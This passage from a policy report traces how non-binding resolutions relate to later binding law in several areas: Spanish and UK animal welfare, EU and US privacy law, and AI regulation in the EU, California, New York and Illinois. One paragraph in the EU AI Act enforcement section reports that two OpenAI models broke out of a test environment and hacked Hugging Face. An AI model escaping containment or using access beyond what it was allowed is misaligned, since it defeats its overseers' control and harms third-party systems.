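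A 2010 EU directive came close to banning experiments on great apes, but it applied to every member state, and the Spanish vote had no obvious influence on it. The directive also changed little for Spanish laboratories, which were not known to be using apes.

In 2023, parliament used a stronger instrument, a binding animal-welfare statute that required the government to present a bill on great apes within three months of the statute taking effect, by the end of that year. The government missed the deadline. In a written answer published by the Congreso de los Diputados, it blamed the early election of July 2023, because a caretaker government cannot introduce bills of this kind. It held a public consultation in July 2024, but the bill was still a draft when it gave that answer.

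The left-wing party Podemos introduced its own bill in May 2026. The Congreso de los Diputados' *Proposición de Ley de grandes simios* (2026) cites the 2008 proposal and the 2023 order as precedents, so the old acknowledgment was still useful, at least as an argument. The bill would have banned selling apes, breeding them in captivity and using them in films or harmful experiments. It also included a public register, inspections and penalties.

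Parliament never passed the apes law. It lapsed with the old parliament when Spain called an early election for 29 November 2026, according to Qué!'s *El adelanto electoral del 29N tumba la agenda verde* (2026). It was one of more than 300 pending measures that lapsed, according to Civio's *Estas son las leyes en tramitación que caen* (2026). The 2023 order is still law, but a new parliament would have to start again with a new bill.

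Campaigners kept asking for a law after the 2008 vote, which suggests that the vote did not satisfy demand for one. A simpler explanation for the delay is that a law on great apes was never urgent enough to take priority over other business. Zoos had reason to object to the breeding ban, and few voters would have punished a minister for waiting another year.

### The UK's sentience act

Article 13 would no longer apply in Britain after it left the EU. In November 2017 the Commons voted 313 to 295 against an amendment that would have kept the article's principle in UK law. Newspapers and campaigners presented this as a vote that animals cannot feel pain. Ministers rejected that interpretation and published a draft bill on sentience within a month. Parliament eventually passed the Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022, and the main cause of this new acknowledgment was the public reaction to losing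 Article 13.

The act requires the environment secretary to maintain an Animal Sentience Committee. The committee may report on whether ministers, in making or carrying out any policy, have given "all due regard" to its possible harmful effects on the welfare of animals as sentient beings. The secretary must give Parliament a written response within three months of a report. Ministers can reject the committee's advice, and a department that ignored animals altogether would face only an unfavourable report.

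The 2022 act creates a standing body and requires the government to reply to it. It places no duty on farmers, fishers, laboratories or pet owners. Their duties come from older laws, above all the Animal Welfare Act 2006, which makes it a crime to cause a protected animal unnecessary suffering.

The first version of the bill covered only vertebrates. The government had commissioned a review of the evidence for sentience in two groups of invertebrates, cephalopods (such as octopuses and squid) and decapods (such as crabs and lobsters). A team led by the philosopher Jonathan Birch at the London School of Economics examined more than 300 studies using eight criteria. Some of the criteria concerned the nervous system, such as whether the animal has receptors for harmful stimuli and brain regions that combine information from different senses. Others concerned behaviour, such as whether it tends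 its wounds or seeks out a painkiller when injured.

The team called the evidence "very strong" if it was confident that a group of animals met at least seven of the criteria, and "strong" if it was confident that the group met five or six. The evidence was very strong for octopuses and strong for true crabs. It was weaker for other groups, including lobsters and squid, often because few researchers had looked for it. The team recommended protecting all cephalopods and decapods, and in November 2021 the government added them to the bill.

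This is a clear case of epistemic guidance, in which a review changed the scope of a law. But the government announced at the same time that the change would not affect existing laws or industry practices such as fishing. The 2022 act also included none of the review's recommendations that would have affected businesses, such as bans on removing crabs' claws and on boiling them alive when other methods are available.

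Ministers could have gone further without a new statute, because the 2006 act lets them extend its protection to invertebrates if science shows that these animals can suffer. They had not used that power when they published an animal-welfare strategy for England in December 2025. In it, they called boiling crabs and lobsters alive unacceptable, but promised guidance on how to kill them rather than a new offence. That was more than the government had offered in 2021, and it probably resulted more from the review than from the committee.

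The committee's direct influence is hard to see in legislation. Britain's most prominent animal-welfare statute since 2022 is the 2024 ban on exporting live farm animals for slaughter or fattening. The Conservatives had promised to restrict that trade in their 2019 manifesto, and ministers introduced a bill to ban it in June 2021, before the committee existed. The committee may have more effect on policies that never become statutes, since officials who expect a report have a reason to consider animals earlier. To test this, researchers would have to compare draft policies with final ones.

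No study appears to have measured whether recognising sentience changes later legislation or enforcement. *Taking Stock of Art. 13 TFEU in EU Agriculture* comes closest, but it relies on reading laws and judgments and has no comparison group. France, New Zealand and Quebec all wrote sentience into their law in 2015, so a difference-in-differences study could provide better evidence by comparing changes in prosecutions, inspection budgets and new welfare rules there with changes in similar places without such a provision.

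### Costs to producers and numbers of animals

Lawmakers have mostly avoided combining wide coverage with strict duties. Article 13 and the UK act cover enormous numbers of animals but require almost nothing of the people who keep them. The seal ban was strict, but it covered a few species that hardly anyone in the EU hunted for profit. The Commission missed its deadline for a cage ban, which would be both broad and strict, and then drafted a 12-year transition.

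The number of animals matters mainly because it increases the cost. Rehousing 135 million hens requires thousands of farmers to borrow money at about the same time, and those farmers already have associations to represent them. Larger numbers did not speed up legislation in these cases, even though more suffering was at stake. Hens have also had less public sympathy than seals, which could explain part of the difference.

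Bans pass more easily after a practice has shrunk or before it has started. British exports of live animals for slaughter had already stopped by 2021, so the 2024 ban ended no existing trade. Washington and California banned octopus farming in 2024, when neither state had an octopus farm. The share of EU hens in cages fell from nearly half in 2020 to about a third in 2025 as shops and food companies switched to cage-free eggs. If the EU bans cages, this shift will have made the ban cheaper and may have contributed more to it than Parliament's vote.

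Spain's proposed apes law failed even though it would have cost little, since it would have affected a small number of animals and a few dozen institutions at most. Legislators also had little reason to hurry, because no industry was waiting for clear rules and no foreign competitor stood to gain from delay. Unlike the seal ban, the bill had no large campaign behind it, and no national bans were threatening to divide the EU's market.

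## Case histories: privacy and data protection

Differing national rules gave the EU a reason to ban seal products, and they affected personal data law even more. In 1973 an American advisory committee and the governments of Western Europe published similar non-binding principles for computerised records within three months of each other. Europe eventually made its principles binding on nearly every organisation that handles personal data. The United States applied its own to federal agencies in 1974, but as of December 2026 it still had no general privacy law for companies.

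### Two sets of principles

The European principles began in 1968, when the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly asked the Committee of Ministers whether existing law protected privacy against modern technology, according to the *Explanatory Report to the Convention for the Protection of Individuals* (1981). A study found that it did not, and the ministers adopted two resolutions. *Resolution (73) 22 on the Protection of the Privacy of Individuals* (1973) set out ten principles for private databases, and *Resolution (74) 29 on the Protection of the Privacy of Individuals* (1974) set out eight for public ones. Governments were to take whatever steps they considered necessary and report "in due course".

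The American principles came from a committee that the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare (HEW) had appointed. It heard more than 100 witnesses, and most of its members probably saw no urgent problem when they started. Its report, HEW's *Records, Computers and the Rights of Citizens*, published in July 1973, proposed a code of *fair information practice* with five principles:

1. Nobody may keep a system of personal records whose existence is secret.
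2. People can find out what information a record contains about them and how the organisation uses it.
3. People can stop an organisation from using their information for a new purpose without their consent.
4. People can correct a record about themselves.
5. Organisations must make sure that their data are reliable enough for the intended use, and must guard against misuse.

The American committee asked for much more than the European ministers did. It wanted Congress to make the code binding on every automated system of personal records, public or private, with criminal penalties and a right to sue. In their first resolution, the European ministers conceded only that legislation might be necessary. Yet American law did not go further than European law, so a more demanding text is not enough to produce a stronger law.

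### From the resolutions to the GDPR

Three binding European texts followed. Convention 108, a Council of Europe treaty, requires the states that ratify it to put its principles into national law. The EU adopted a directive in 1995 and replaced it with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in 2016.

| Subject | Resolutions, 1973–74 | Convention 108, 1981 | Directive, 1995 | GDPR, 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
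| Relevance of data | "Appropriate and relevant" | "Adequate, relevant and not excessive" | As in 1981 | "Adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" |
| New uses | Only with authorisation | None incompatible with the original purpose | As in 1981 | As in 1981, with some exceptions |
| Storage | Rules should set time limits | No longer than the purpose requires | As in 1981 | As in 1981, with some exceptions |
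| Access | A right to know what a file contains | A right to obtain the data | As in 1981, with more detail | A right to a free copy |
| Independent regulator | Not mentioned | Not required | Required in every member state | Required, with fines of up to 4% of worldwide turnover |

The Council of Europe calls the resolutions' principles the "point of departure" for the convention's central chapter, and the directive's preamble describes its own principles as building on the convention's. This is strong evidence that the resolutions served as a draft. But the process was slow. Five years passed between the Assembly's request and the first resolution, more than seven between that resolution and the convention, and almost 15 between the convention and the directive. The GDPR took effect in 2018, half a century after the Assembly's request.

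The resolutions probably did much less to bring about the first national laws. The Council of Europe counts seven countries that had general data protection laws within five years of the second resolution: Austria, Denmark, France, West Germany, Luxembourg, Norway and Sweden. But Sweden passed its law in May 1973, before either resolution. The German state of Hesse had passed one in 1970, and the West German government introduced a federal bill in the same month as the first resolution. In France, the main trigger was a scandal in 1974, when *Le Monde* revealed a government plan to link files on citizens. Governments across the West were buying computers and worrying about the same dangers, which could have led to both the resolutions and the laws.

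The national laws also resembled one another closely. Their drafters might have copied from the resolutions, but some of the resemblance would have arisen anyway, because HEW's committee wrote a very similar list without using the resolutions.

The convention was also planned before the resolutions were adopted. In 1972, the experts drafting the resolutions said that a binding international agreement should follow national legislation, and Europe's justice ministers made a similar suggestion that year. This is close to what Abbott and Snidal mean by a way station to harder law. The resolutions helped carry out an existing plan for a treaty.

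Trade made Convention 108 more urgent. Companies could move their files to a "data haven", a country with weak rules or none, and some governments responded by requiring a licence to export personal data. Banks, travel companies and credit-card firms were already sending data across borders. Under the convention, governments that accepted a common minimum of protection would, as a rule, stop restricting transfers to one another.

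### The European Parliament and the regulators

The European Parliament asked for a directive in 1975 and adopted further resolutions in 1976, 1979 and 1982. The Commission chose to wait for Convention 108, and in 1981 it only recommended that member states ratify the convention. It did not propose a directive until 1990. Parliament's requests may have kept the subject under discussion, but a 15-year delay is poor evidence that they persuaded the Commission.

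By 1990, five of the EU's twelve member states, including Italy and Spain, had no general data protection law. Regulators in the other seven could restrict transfers of personal data to those countries. In 1989 the French authority refused to let Fiat send employees' records from France to Italy until the company signed a contract promising to protect them. Disputes like this threatened to divide the single market, which the EU was trying to complete by the end of 1992.

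Newman (2008), in *Building Transnational Civil Liberties*, argues that these regulators were the main force behind the directive. The Commission, powerful member states and industry all resisted European rules, so it is hard to argue that a strong directive was coming anyway. The regulators had expertise, legal authority and contacts in other countries. Rossi (2018), in *How the Snowden Revelations Saved the EU General Data Protection Regulation*, summarises Newman's account as showing that they could also credibly threaten to hold up European integration by blocking data transfers.

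The directive required an independent regulator in every member state, but its common rules also ended the regulators' power to block transfers within the EU. Rossi argues that losing this leverage made it harder for them to resist companies' lobbying over the GDPR, which the Commission proposed in January 2012. Facebook's lobbyists included a former member of the European Parliament, and Google had hired a former Commission official. By mid-2013 Parliament seemed likely to weaken the proposal, perhaps leaving it weaker than the 1995 directive.

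In June 2013, newspapers began publishing Edward Snowden's documents about American mass surveillance. Rossi counted articles in leading newspapers from the five largest EU countries and found that coverage of internet privacy tripled. In March 2014, Parliament backed a strong version of the GDPR by 621 votes to 10. There was no comparison group, but the timing suggests that the leaks mattered, as does the fact that the members were mostly the same people who had been ready to weaken the proposal. The leaks may have strengthened the law, but they did not prompt it, since the Commission had proposed it 17 months earlier.

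### The Privacy Act and the 1977 commission

The United States moved faster than Europe at first. Congress passed the Privacy Act in December 1974, 17 months after HEW's report, and *History of the Privacy Act of 1974* calls that report one of the more significant influences on it. The act lets people see and correct many of the records that federal agencies keep about them, and sue an agency that refuses. HEW's principles therefore became binding, at least for the federal government.

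The Watergate scandal, which forced President Nixon to resign in August 1974, helps to explain why Congress passed the Privacy Act of 1974 quickly and kept its scope narrow. The scandal had made Americans fear that their government, rather than their bank, would misuse their files. The original Senate bill would also have covered private organisations and created a federal privacy board. President Ford opposed a board with regulatory powers, and Congress settled for a temporary commission to study the private sector. HEW's committee had also doubted that the country needed an agency to regulate all personal-data systems, or that the public would support one.

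In July 1977, the Privacy Protection Study Commission's *Personal Privacy in an Information Society* concluded that neither law nor technology gave people the tools to protect their interests in records about them. One of its examples was Mitchell Miller, a Georgia businessman suspected of involvement with an illegal distillery. Miller's banks gave Treasury agents copies of his records without telling him. In 1976 the Supreme Court held that Miller had no legitimate expectation of privacy in the records because they belonged to the banks.

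The commission recommended different measures for different industries and relied partly on voluntary action by employers. It also wanted a permanent Federal Privacy Board, which Congress never created. The American preference for separate laws for different industries therefore came from the official body that had studied the problem most closely, as well as from industry.

### Sector laws and what came before them

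Congress did pass binding privacy laws for particular kinds of record, usually after an event that made the danger easy to understand.

| Law or rule | What came before it |
|---|---|
| Right to Financial Privacy Act, 1978 | The Supreme Court's ruling against Miller |
| Video Privacy Protection Act, 1988 | A newspaper published a list of films that Robert Bork, a Supreme Court nominee, had rented |
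| Driver's Privacy Protection Act, 1994 | A stalker murdered the actress Rebecca Schaeffer after a private investigator got her address from motor-vehicle records |
| Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, 1998 | The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) found that 89% of the children's websites it surveyed collected personal information |
| Health privacy rule, 2000 | Congress missed its own deadline for passing a health privacy law |

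These triggers show what can get a narrow bill through Congress, but a list of successful laws leaves out scandals that produced nothing. In 2017, for example, the credit bureau Equifax revealed that hackers had stolen data on more than 140 million people, and no general privacy law followed.

The health privacy rule resulted more from the design of an earlier statute than from a scandal. In 1996 Congress gave itself three years to pass a health privacy law and ordered the health department to write binding rules if no law passed. Congress missed the deadline, and the department wrote the rules. Most acknowledgments with a deadline have no such fallback, so legislators face few consequences if they miss the deadline.

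### General bills and resolutions since 2009

In January 2009 the House of Representatives voted 402 to 0 to support a National Data Privacy Day, and the Senate adopted a similar resolution two days later. The date, 28 January, is the anniversary of Convention 108's opening for signature. The convention requires its parties to pass data protection laws, but the House resolution only encouraged local governments and teachers to raise awareness, and individuals to protect their own information. Nobody had a reason to vote against that, so the vote was almost no evidence of support for regulation.

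The White House went further in February 2012, a month after the Commission proposed the GDPR. It published a Consumer Privacy Bill of Rights with seven principles, including limits on collection and rights of access and correction, and asked Congress to make them law. Meanwhile, officials brought companies and campaigners together to write voluntary codes. Consumer groups walked out of the talks on facial recognition in 2015, and Congress never took up the draft bill that the White House published that year.

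The most promising general bill came in 2022, when a House committee approved the American Data Privacy and Protection Act by 53 votes to 2. The full House never voted on it. The bill would have overridden many state laws, and California's lawmakers and privacy regulator objected. In 2024 the chairs of the two responsible committees, a Republican and a Democrat, tried again with the American Privacy Rights Act, which would also have broadly overridden state laws. That bill failed too.

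House Republicans introduced the SECURE Data Act in April 2026. According to Roll Call's *Consent questions raised at data privacy bill hearing* (2026), it would let people delete their data and opt out of its sale. It would also limit collection to what is "adequate, relevant, and reasonably necessary". That wording is close to Convention 108's, but the bill measures necessity against whatever purposes a company has disclosed. Caitriona Fitzgerald of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, told a House hearing that companies could therefore keep collecting what they liked if they mentioned it in a privacy policy. The bill would also preempt related state laws and would not let individuals sue.

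By September the bill had little chance of passing before the end of the year. Cobun Zweifel-Keegan of the privacy association IAPP called the likelihood "vanishingly small" (Quinlan, 2026, *Federal privacy law highly unlikely in 2026*). Legislation on children's privacy had made more progress. Roll Call's *Bipartisan changes expected to kids’ internet safety bill* (2026) reported in June that leading House members had agreed on a bill with provisions on privacy and data brokers, companies that trade in personal information.

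California had already passed the first broad state consumer privacy law in 2018, to persuade a wealthy campaigner to withdraw a stricter measure from the ballot. By November 2026, 23 states had such laws, according to *CCIA Report Highlights Expanding State Privacy Regulation* (Jones, 2026). Alabama, Louisiana, Oklahoma and Vermont had all joined that year. The count comes from a technology trade association that wants a single national standard, so the association has no obvious reason to play down the differences between states.

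The state laws are binding, but most are weaker than the GDPR. Solove (2026), in *Understanding the Patchwork of U.S. State Consumer Privacy Laws*, explains that nearly all of them let companies decide what to collect as long as they tell people and offer some choice. Fines typically range from $5,000 to $10,000 per violation, and many laws give companies 30 to 60 days to fix a problem first. State attorneys general usually enforce the laws alongside their other work, and only California has a dedicated agency.

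### Why the results differed

Some scholars attribute Europe's stricter rules to culture, particularly memories of fascist and communist surveillance or an older idea of personal dignity. Culture may have helped, but it does not easily explain why an American committee asked for stronger law in 1973 than European ministers did, or why the European Parliament nearly weakened the GDPR 40 years later.

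Newman's explanation, that Europe built regulators early, fits the 1995 directive well. The regulators existed before the directive, wanted it, and could pressure opponents by stopping data transfers. The explanation fits the GDPR less well, because by then the regulators had lost that power and needed the help of Snowden's disclosures. It also cannot explain the first national laws, which created the regulators.

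American experience suggests that having a regulator is not enough. In May 2000 the FTC voted 3 to 2 to ask Congress for a general online privacy law. Congress did not pass one, and the following year a new FTC chairman withdrew the request. The FTC had expertise and could sue companies for deceiving their customers, but without a new law from Congress it could not stop them from trading data.

Self-regulation may have absorbed some of the demand for an American law. In 1976 Willis Ware, who had chaired HEW's committee, reported in *Privacy Issues and the Private Sector* that the study commission's hearings had prompted many private companies to act voluntarily. The clearest evidence comes from 1999, when the FTC advised Congress against legislation because it wanted to give industry's voluntary efforts more time. This substitution effect on an official adviser resembles the one Malhotra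 and colleagues found in their experiments. The FTC reversed its advice a year later, after finding that only about 20% of the websites in its random sample followed four basic fair information practices.

Voluntary promises also reduced the pressure from abroad. The directive let European governments block transfers to countries with inadequate protection, and Schwartz (2013) notes that this power increased Europe's influence over privacy law elsewhere. Under the Safe Harbour agreement of 2000, though, American companies could receive European data by promising to follow privacy principles, so Congress did not have to change the law. Congress still passed no general privacy law after the EU's Court of Justice struck the agreement down in 2015, which suggests that the agreement had not been the main obstacle.

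Self-regulation therefore probably explains a delay of a year or two around 1999, and perhaps some of the earlier inaction. It does not explain the failures since 2018 well. Nearly half the states have passed laws and a House committee approved a strong bill almost unanimously, so voluntary promises clearly had not satisfied everyone. David Saunders, a privacy lawyer whom Quinlan interviewed, attributes some of the failures to lawmakers from California and other states who refused to give up their own rules. Disagreement over whether individuals should be able to sue has been another obstacle.

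States with stronger laws now have regulators to defend those laws, much as some European countries did in the 1980s. Law360's *State Privacy Enforcer Consortium Adds Vermont To Ranks* reports that 12 state regulators are cooperating on enforcement. But European regulators used their leverage to raise the common standard, while California's regulator has mainly opposed federal bills that would lower the state's standard. Both responses make sense because the 1995 directive gave every member state an independent regulator in return for the free movement of data, whereas the SECURE Data Act would preempt state laws without creating a new federal privacy agency.

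## AI resolutions that were followed by law in the European Union and US states

The European Parliament first asked for a law on robots and AI in February 2017, ten months after it approved the GDPR. The EU's AI Act took effect seven and a half years after that request. California's legislature endorsed a set of AI principles in 2018 and passed a law on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, in 2025. The two sequences have little in common except that a symbolic text came years before a binding one.

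### The robotics resolution of 2017

The European Parliament's *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017) asked the Commission to propose legislation on the legal questions that robots and AI would raise over the next 10 to 15 years. The first was civil liability, or who should pay when a machine that learns from experience injures somebody in a way its maker could not have foreseen. The resolution also asked the Commission to consider a register of advanced robots and a European agency for robotics and AI with its own budget and technical staff. One of its opening statements acknowledges that in the long term AI "could surpass human intellectual capacity".

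The request was a legislative initiative (INL), so it needed the votes of 376 of the 751 members. Sources report different counts, but both exceed that threshold. EU Reporter's *Robots and artificial intelligence* (2017) gives 396 to 123, with 85 abstentions, while the summary in the European Parliament's *Civil law rules on robotics* gives 451 to 138, with 20 abstentions.

The last of the six options the Commission was to study drew the most attention. Under it, the most sophisticated robots might eventually become "electronic persons", responsible for making good any damage they caused. This status was closer to the legal personality of a company than to human rights, and its purpose was to compensate victims rather than to protect robots. The resolution also stated that, for the time being, responsibility must lie with a human.

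In 2018, 162 experts criticised the idea of robot personhood in an open letter to the Commission. Mady Delvaux, who had steered the resolution through Parliament, replied that members had only asked for an analysis, according to Agence Europe's *Mady Delvaux says European Parliament does not want to give robots human*. In Science|Business' *EU to boost artificial intelligence research spend to €1.5B*, Commission vice-president Andrus Ansip says of robot personhood, "I don't think it will happen", and doubts that a vacuum cleaner needs human rights. Elżbieta Bieńkowska, the industry commissioner, disagreed with Parliament's remark about the long term, saying that robots would never become smarter than humans.

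An expert group appointed by the Commission then found legal personality unnecessary, as Agence Europe reported in *Experts suggest that Commission should limit itself to 'adjustments'*. *Gradient Legal Personhood for AI Systems* describes the practical objection that whoever is liable for damage needs assets to pay for it, so lawmakers would first have to let robots own assets. By 2020 Parliament had also dropped the idea, and some US states have since passed laws against AI personhood.

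The request for legislation also went unmet at first. *Artificial Intelligence Governance and Ethics* (2019) notes that the Commission had still not made the proposal more than two years later. By then the Commission had a group of 52 experts, who finished ethics guidelines in April 2019. This counts as a study or committee on the ladder of outcomes.

### Two requests on the same day

On 20 October 2020, Parliament again asked the Commission for legislation, this time in two legislative-initiative resolutions (INLs). In one it requested binding rules on the ethics and risks of AI, and in the other it requested rules on civil liability. Few other cases come as close to a controlled comparison, because the same members adopted both resolutions by the same procedure and the Commission had promised to answer every INL with a legislative act.

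| | Ethics and risk | Liability |
|---|---|---|
| Votes for and against | 559 to 44 | 626 to 25 |
| Abstentions | 88 | 40 |
| Commission's proposal | April 2021 | September 2022 |
| Result | AI Act, adopted in 2024 | Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 |

The vote summaries in the European Parliament's *Framework of ethical aspects of artificial intelligence, robotics and related technologies* (2020) and *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence* (2020) each add up to 691 votes. Only the liability request failed, although it won 91% of the votes and the ethics request won 81%. The form of the requests cannot explain the difference in outcome either, because both had the same addressee, the same duty to reply and a detailed draft attached.

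The Commission was already planning to legislate on AI before either vote. *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) traces the first public sign of the AI Act to "a cryptic few sentences" in a Commission paper for a 2019 leaders' meeting in Sibiu, Romania. That July, von der Leyen promised AI legislation in the political guidelines she used to seek Parliament's support. In February 2020 the Commission published a White Paper on AI and a report on liability. By the week of the vote, a proposal was expected in early 2021, according to Wired-Gov's *AI rules*.

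The Commission's plan also covered liability. Agence Europe's *Parliament supports a mandatory liability regime for high-risk artificial intelligence systems* quotes the Commission's work programme as calling for legislation on "security, liability, fundamental rights and data aspects". The existing plan is therefore the best explanation for both proposals, although it cannot explain why only one became law.

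The 2017 resolution came two years before the Sibiu paper, so it might have influenced that plan. But governments and companies were also paying more attention to AI in those years, and the Commission began with a different subject from the one Parliament had put first.

### What the AI Act took from the request

| Parliament's request, 2020 | AI Act, 2024 |
|---|---|
| Compulsory assessment of high-risk AI | Yes, but companies assess most systems themselves |
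| Certificate of ethical compliance from a national authority | No, a product-safety marking instead |
| Telling users that they are dealing with AI | Yes |
| Temporary deactivation of unsafe systems | People overseeing a high-risk system must be able to stop it |
| Limits on biometric recognition | Yes, including some bans |
| An independent supervisor in each member state | Yes |
| A right to redress | A right to complain, but no new right to compensation |
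| Principles of gender equality, social responsibility and environmental protection | Mostly left to voluntary codes |

Much of the large overlap between Parliament's request and the AI Act goes back to the White Paper, which had proposed compulsory requirements for high-risk AI and checks before sale eight months earlier. The more distinctive parts of Parliament's request, such as the ethics certificate and the social and environmental principles, mostly disappeared or became voluntary. If both texts drew on the White Paper, their similarity is weak evidence that the request influenced the Act.

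The Act credits Parliament with asking for the protection of ethical principles, and a footnote to that passage cites the ethics resolution. The footnote is reproduced in *Recital (5)*, part of an annotated copy of the Act. This citation is a small version of the "legislative footprint" that Maurer and Wolf suggested. It shows that the drafters wanted to give Parliament credit, but not which rules they would have left out without Parliament's request.

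Parliament had far more influence over the Act once it could amend the text. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, in the middle of the negotiations. Parliament and the member states' governments then agreed on duties for companies that provide *general-purpose AI models*, which can perform many different tasks. These duties are the part of the Act that deals most directly with frontier AI, but neither the 2020 request nor the Commission's 2021 proposal had contained them.

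### Why the liability request failed

In the resolution, the European Parliament called for *strict liability* for high-risk AI, which means that a victim does not have to prove that anybody was at fault. The operator would pay, as a car's owner does in some countries. Parliament also asked for a complete list of high-risk systems, which the Commission would review at least every six months, and expected operators to carry insurance.

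The directive the Commission proposed in 2022 was much weaker. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presumed that a company's fault had caused the harm, but victims would still have had to show fault. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it did not expect an agreement, the same reason it had given for withdrawing its proposals on cloned animals.

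Unlike with the AI Act, the EU had another way to meet part of the request. In the same resolution, Parliament had asked the Commission to revise the Product Liability Directive, under which manufacturers pay for damage from defective products, and to clarify whether it covered digital products. In 2024 the EU adopted a revised directive that expressly covers software, including AI, and applies to products sold from 9 December 2026. Opponents could therefore argue that a second law was unnecessary. Parliament itself had seen "no need for a complete revision" of existing liability rules.

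Timing also mattered. The Commission proposed the liability directive 17 months after the AI Act. By 2025, the Act had already passed and the Commission was trying to cut regulation to help European companies compete. If it had proposed the liability directive before the Act, the liability rules might have survived, though perhaps some of the Act would not have. Two cases are too few to separate the effect of timing from that of the overlapping directive, but both factors explain the different outcomes more convincingly than any difference between the two resolutions.

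### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties on general-purpose models began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) explains that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate models, order changes and impose fines. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) puts the maximum fine at 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also restrict a model's access to the EU market.

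According to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026), providers of the most advanced models must address risks that include cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of human control. These duties are enforceable and carry penalties, which puts them at the most binding end of the range from symbolic acknowledgment to regulation.

Staffing and institutions have lagged behind enforcement powers. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the unit that evaluates models had 36 people when enforcement began. They have to examine models from some of the world's richest companies. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only 8 of the 27 member states had told the Commission which authority would be their single point of contact.

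In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. According to 高, Brando Benifei, who had helped lead Parliament's work on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of this from a company's blog post. The episode shows how much a regulator depends on hearing about incidents in time, though it was not a fair test of the Commission's enforcement powers, which had not yet taken effect. The Commission has since opened separate channels for whistleblowers and for complaints from the public and from companies that build on other firms' models.

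An amending law, the AI Omnibus, postponed most of the rules for high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for high-risk AI built into regulated products from August 2027 to August 2028. These rules are the core of what Parliament requested in 2020, and companies will not have to follow them until more than seven years after that vote. The rules on general-purpose models, which Parliament did not request in 2020, are already enforceable.

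The same amending law that delayed parts of the binding law also extended it by banning AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexually explicit content without the consent of the person shown. The bans took effect on 2 December 2026.

### California's resolution and its frontier AI law

In August 2018 California's legislature unanimously endorsed the 23 *Asilomar AI Principles*, which researchers had drawn up the year before at a conference organised by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks. The principles include planning for and reducing catastrophic risks in proportion to their expected impact, and cooperation among developers so that competition does not lead them to cut corners on safety. The resolution did not impose duties, name an agency or request legislation.

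Senator Scott Wiener introduced a binding bill, SB 1047, in February 2024. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write safety plans, hire outside auditors and be able to shut their models down. The state could have sued them over catastrophic harm. The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, arguing that it singled out the largest models and could give the public a false sense of security. He asked a group of experts for advice instead.

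Wiener followed much of that advice in his next bill, SB 53, which became law in September 2025. The largest developers must publish how they manage catastrophic risks, report serious safety incidents to the state's emergency office and protect employees who raise concerns. California's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Unlike SB 1047, the law does not require outside audits or a way to shut models down.

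There is almost no sign that the 2018 resolution contributed to SB 53. Its author, Kevin Kiley, was a Republican who had left the state legislature before Wiener, a Democrat, introduced SB 1047 or SB 53. Wiener was already a state senator in 2018, but the resolution passed unanimously, so supporting it would not distinguish him from colleagues who never wrote an AI law. Neither bill's findings mention the resolution, and SB 53's findings cite the governor's experts. The resolution also does not seem to have played a part in the public debate over either bill.

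There is clearer evidence of a common cause. The Future of Life Institute also supported SB 1047, as did some prominent researchers who had signed the principles, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Their concern about catastrophic risk predated both texts, and rapid progress in AI after 2022 gave legislators a new reason to take it seriously.

The resolution was also a poor guide to who would oppose a law. Research leaders at Google, Facebook (now Meta) and OpenAI had endorsed the Asilomar principles, but all three companies opposed SB 1047. In May 2025, Kiley, by then in the US House of Representatives, voted for a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing AI laws for ten years. The bill also covered taxes and many other subjects, so the vote is weak evidence of Kiley's view of AI, but it does show that a general endorsement commits people to very little.

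SB 1047 was vetoed, but it contributed more to SB 53 than the resolution did. Opponents had to name the duties they objected to, and the veto led directly to the expert report on which SB 53 relied. An earlier statement of intent, SB 294, may have helped Wiener prepare SB 1047. He introduced SB 294 in September 2023, five months before SB 1047, and it mostly set out what a future law should contain. Because Wiener was already planning that law, SB 294 is better understood as an early draft than as a cause.

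### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed a frontier AI bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after negotiating changes that brought it much closer to California's law. From January 2027, large developers must report safety incidents within 72 hours, and a new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee them, whereas California gave the work to existing offices. Illinois had also passed a frontier AI law by September 2026.

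Neither state appears to have begun with a resolution like California's. If that is right, the three laws suggest that a symbolic acknowledgment was unnecessary, since all three states regulated but only California passed a resolution first. New York drew instead on California's statute, which supplied what the Asilomar resolution could not have: tested definitions and duties that companies had already accepted.

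In these states the symbolic text came after the laws. On 3 September 2026, in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026), the five legislators who had led the three bills called on AI companies to agree on a framework for limiting the pace of development, with independent verification. They described such coordination as probably the only thing that can prevent a catastrophe, but none of their laws requires it. The statement is closer than anything in SB 53 to the Asilomar principle on cooperation between developers, though it does not cite the Asilomar principles or go as far as the proposals to ban superintelligence.

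Statements like this could produce a substitution effect if companies responded with a voluntary agreement and legislators then decided to wait. The American privacy regulator did something similar in 1999. Bores and colleagues tried to prevent substitution by writing that the framework would not replace government action, and that they were turning to the companies because AI was likely to advance faster than governments could act. Their assurance is believable because all five had already passed a binding law.

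### Resolutions against federal preemption

State laws can lose their force if Congress preempts them. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed the budget bill with a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws, but on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Supporters then tried and failed to add a moratorium to the annual defence bill. On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order on a national AI policy. According to the Pennsylvania General Assembly's *House Resolution No. 425* (2026), the order included plans for a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and for restrictions on broadband funding.

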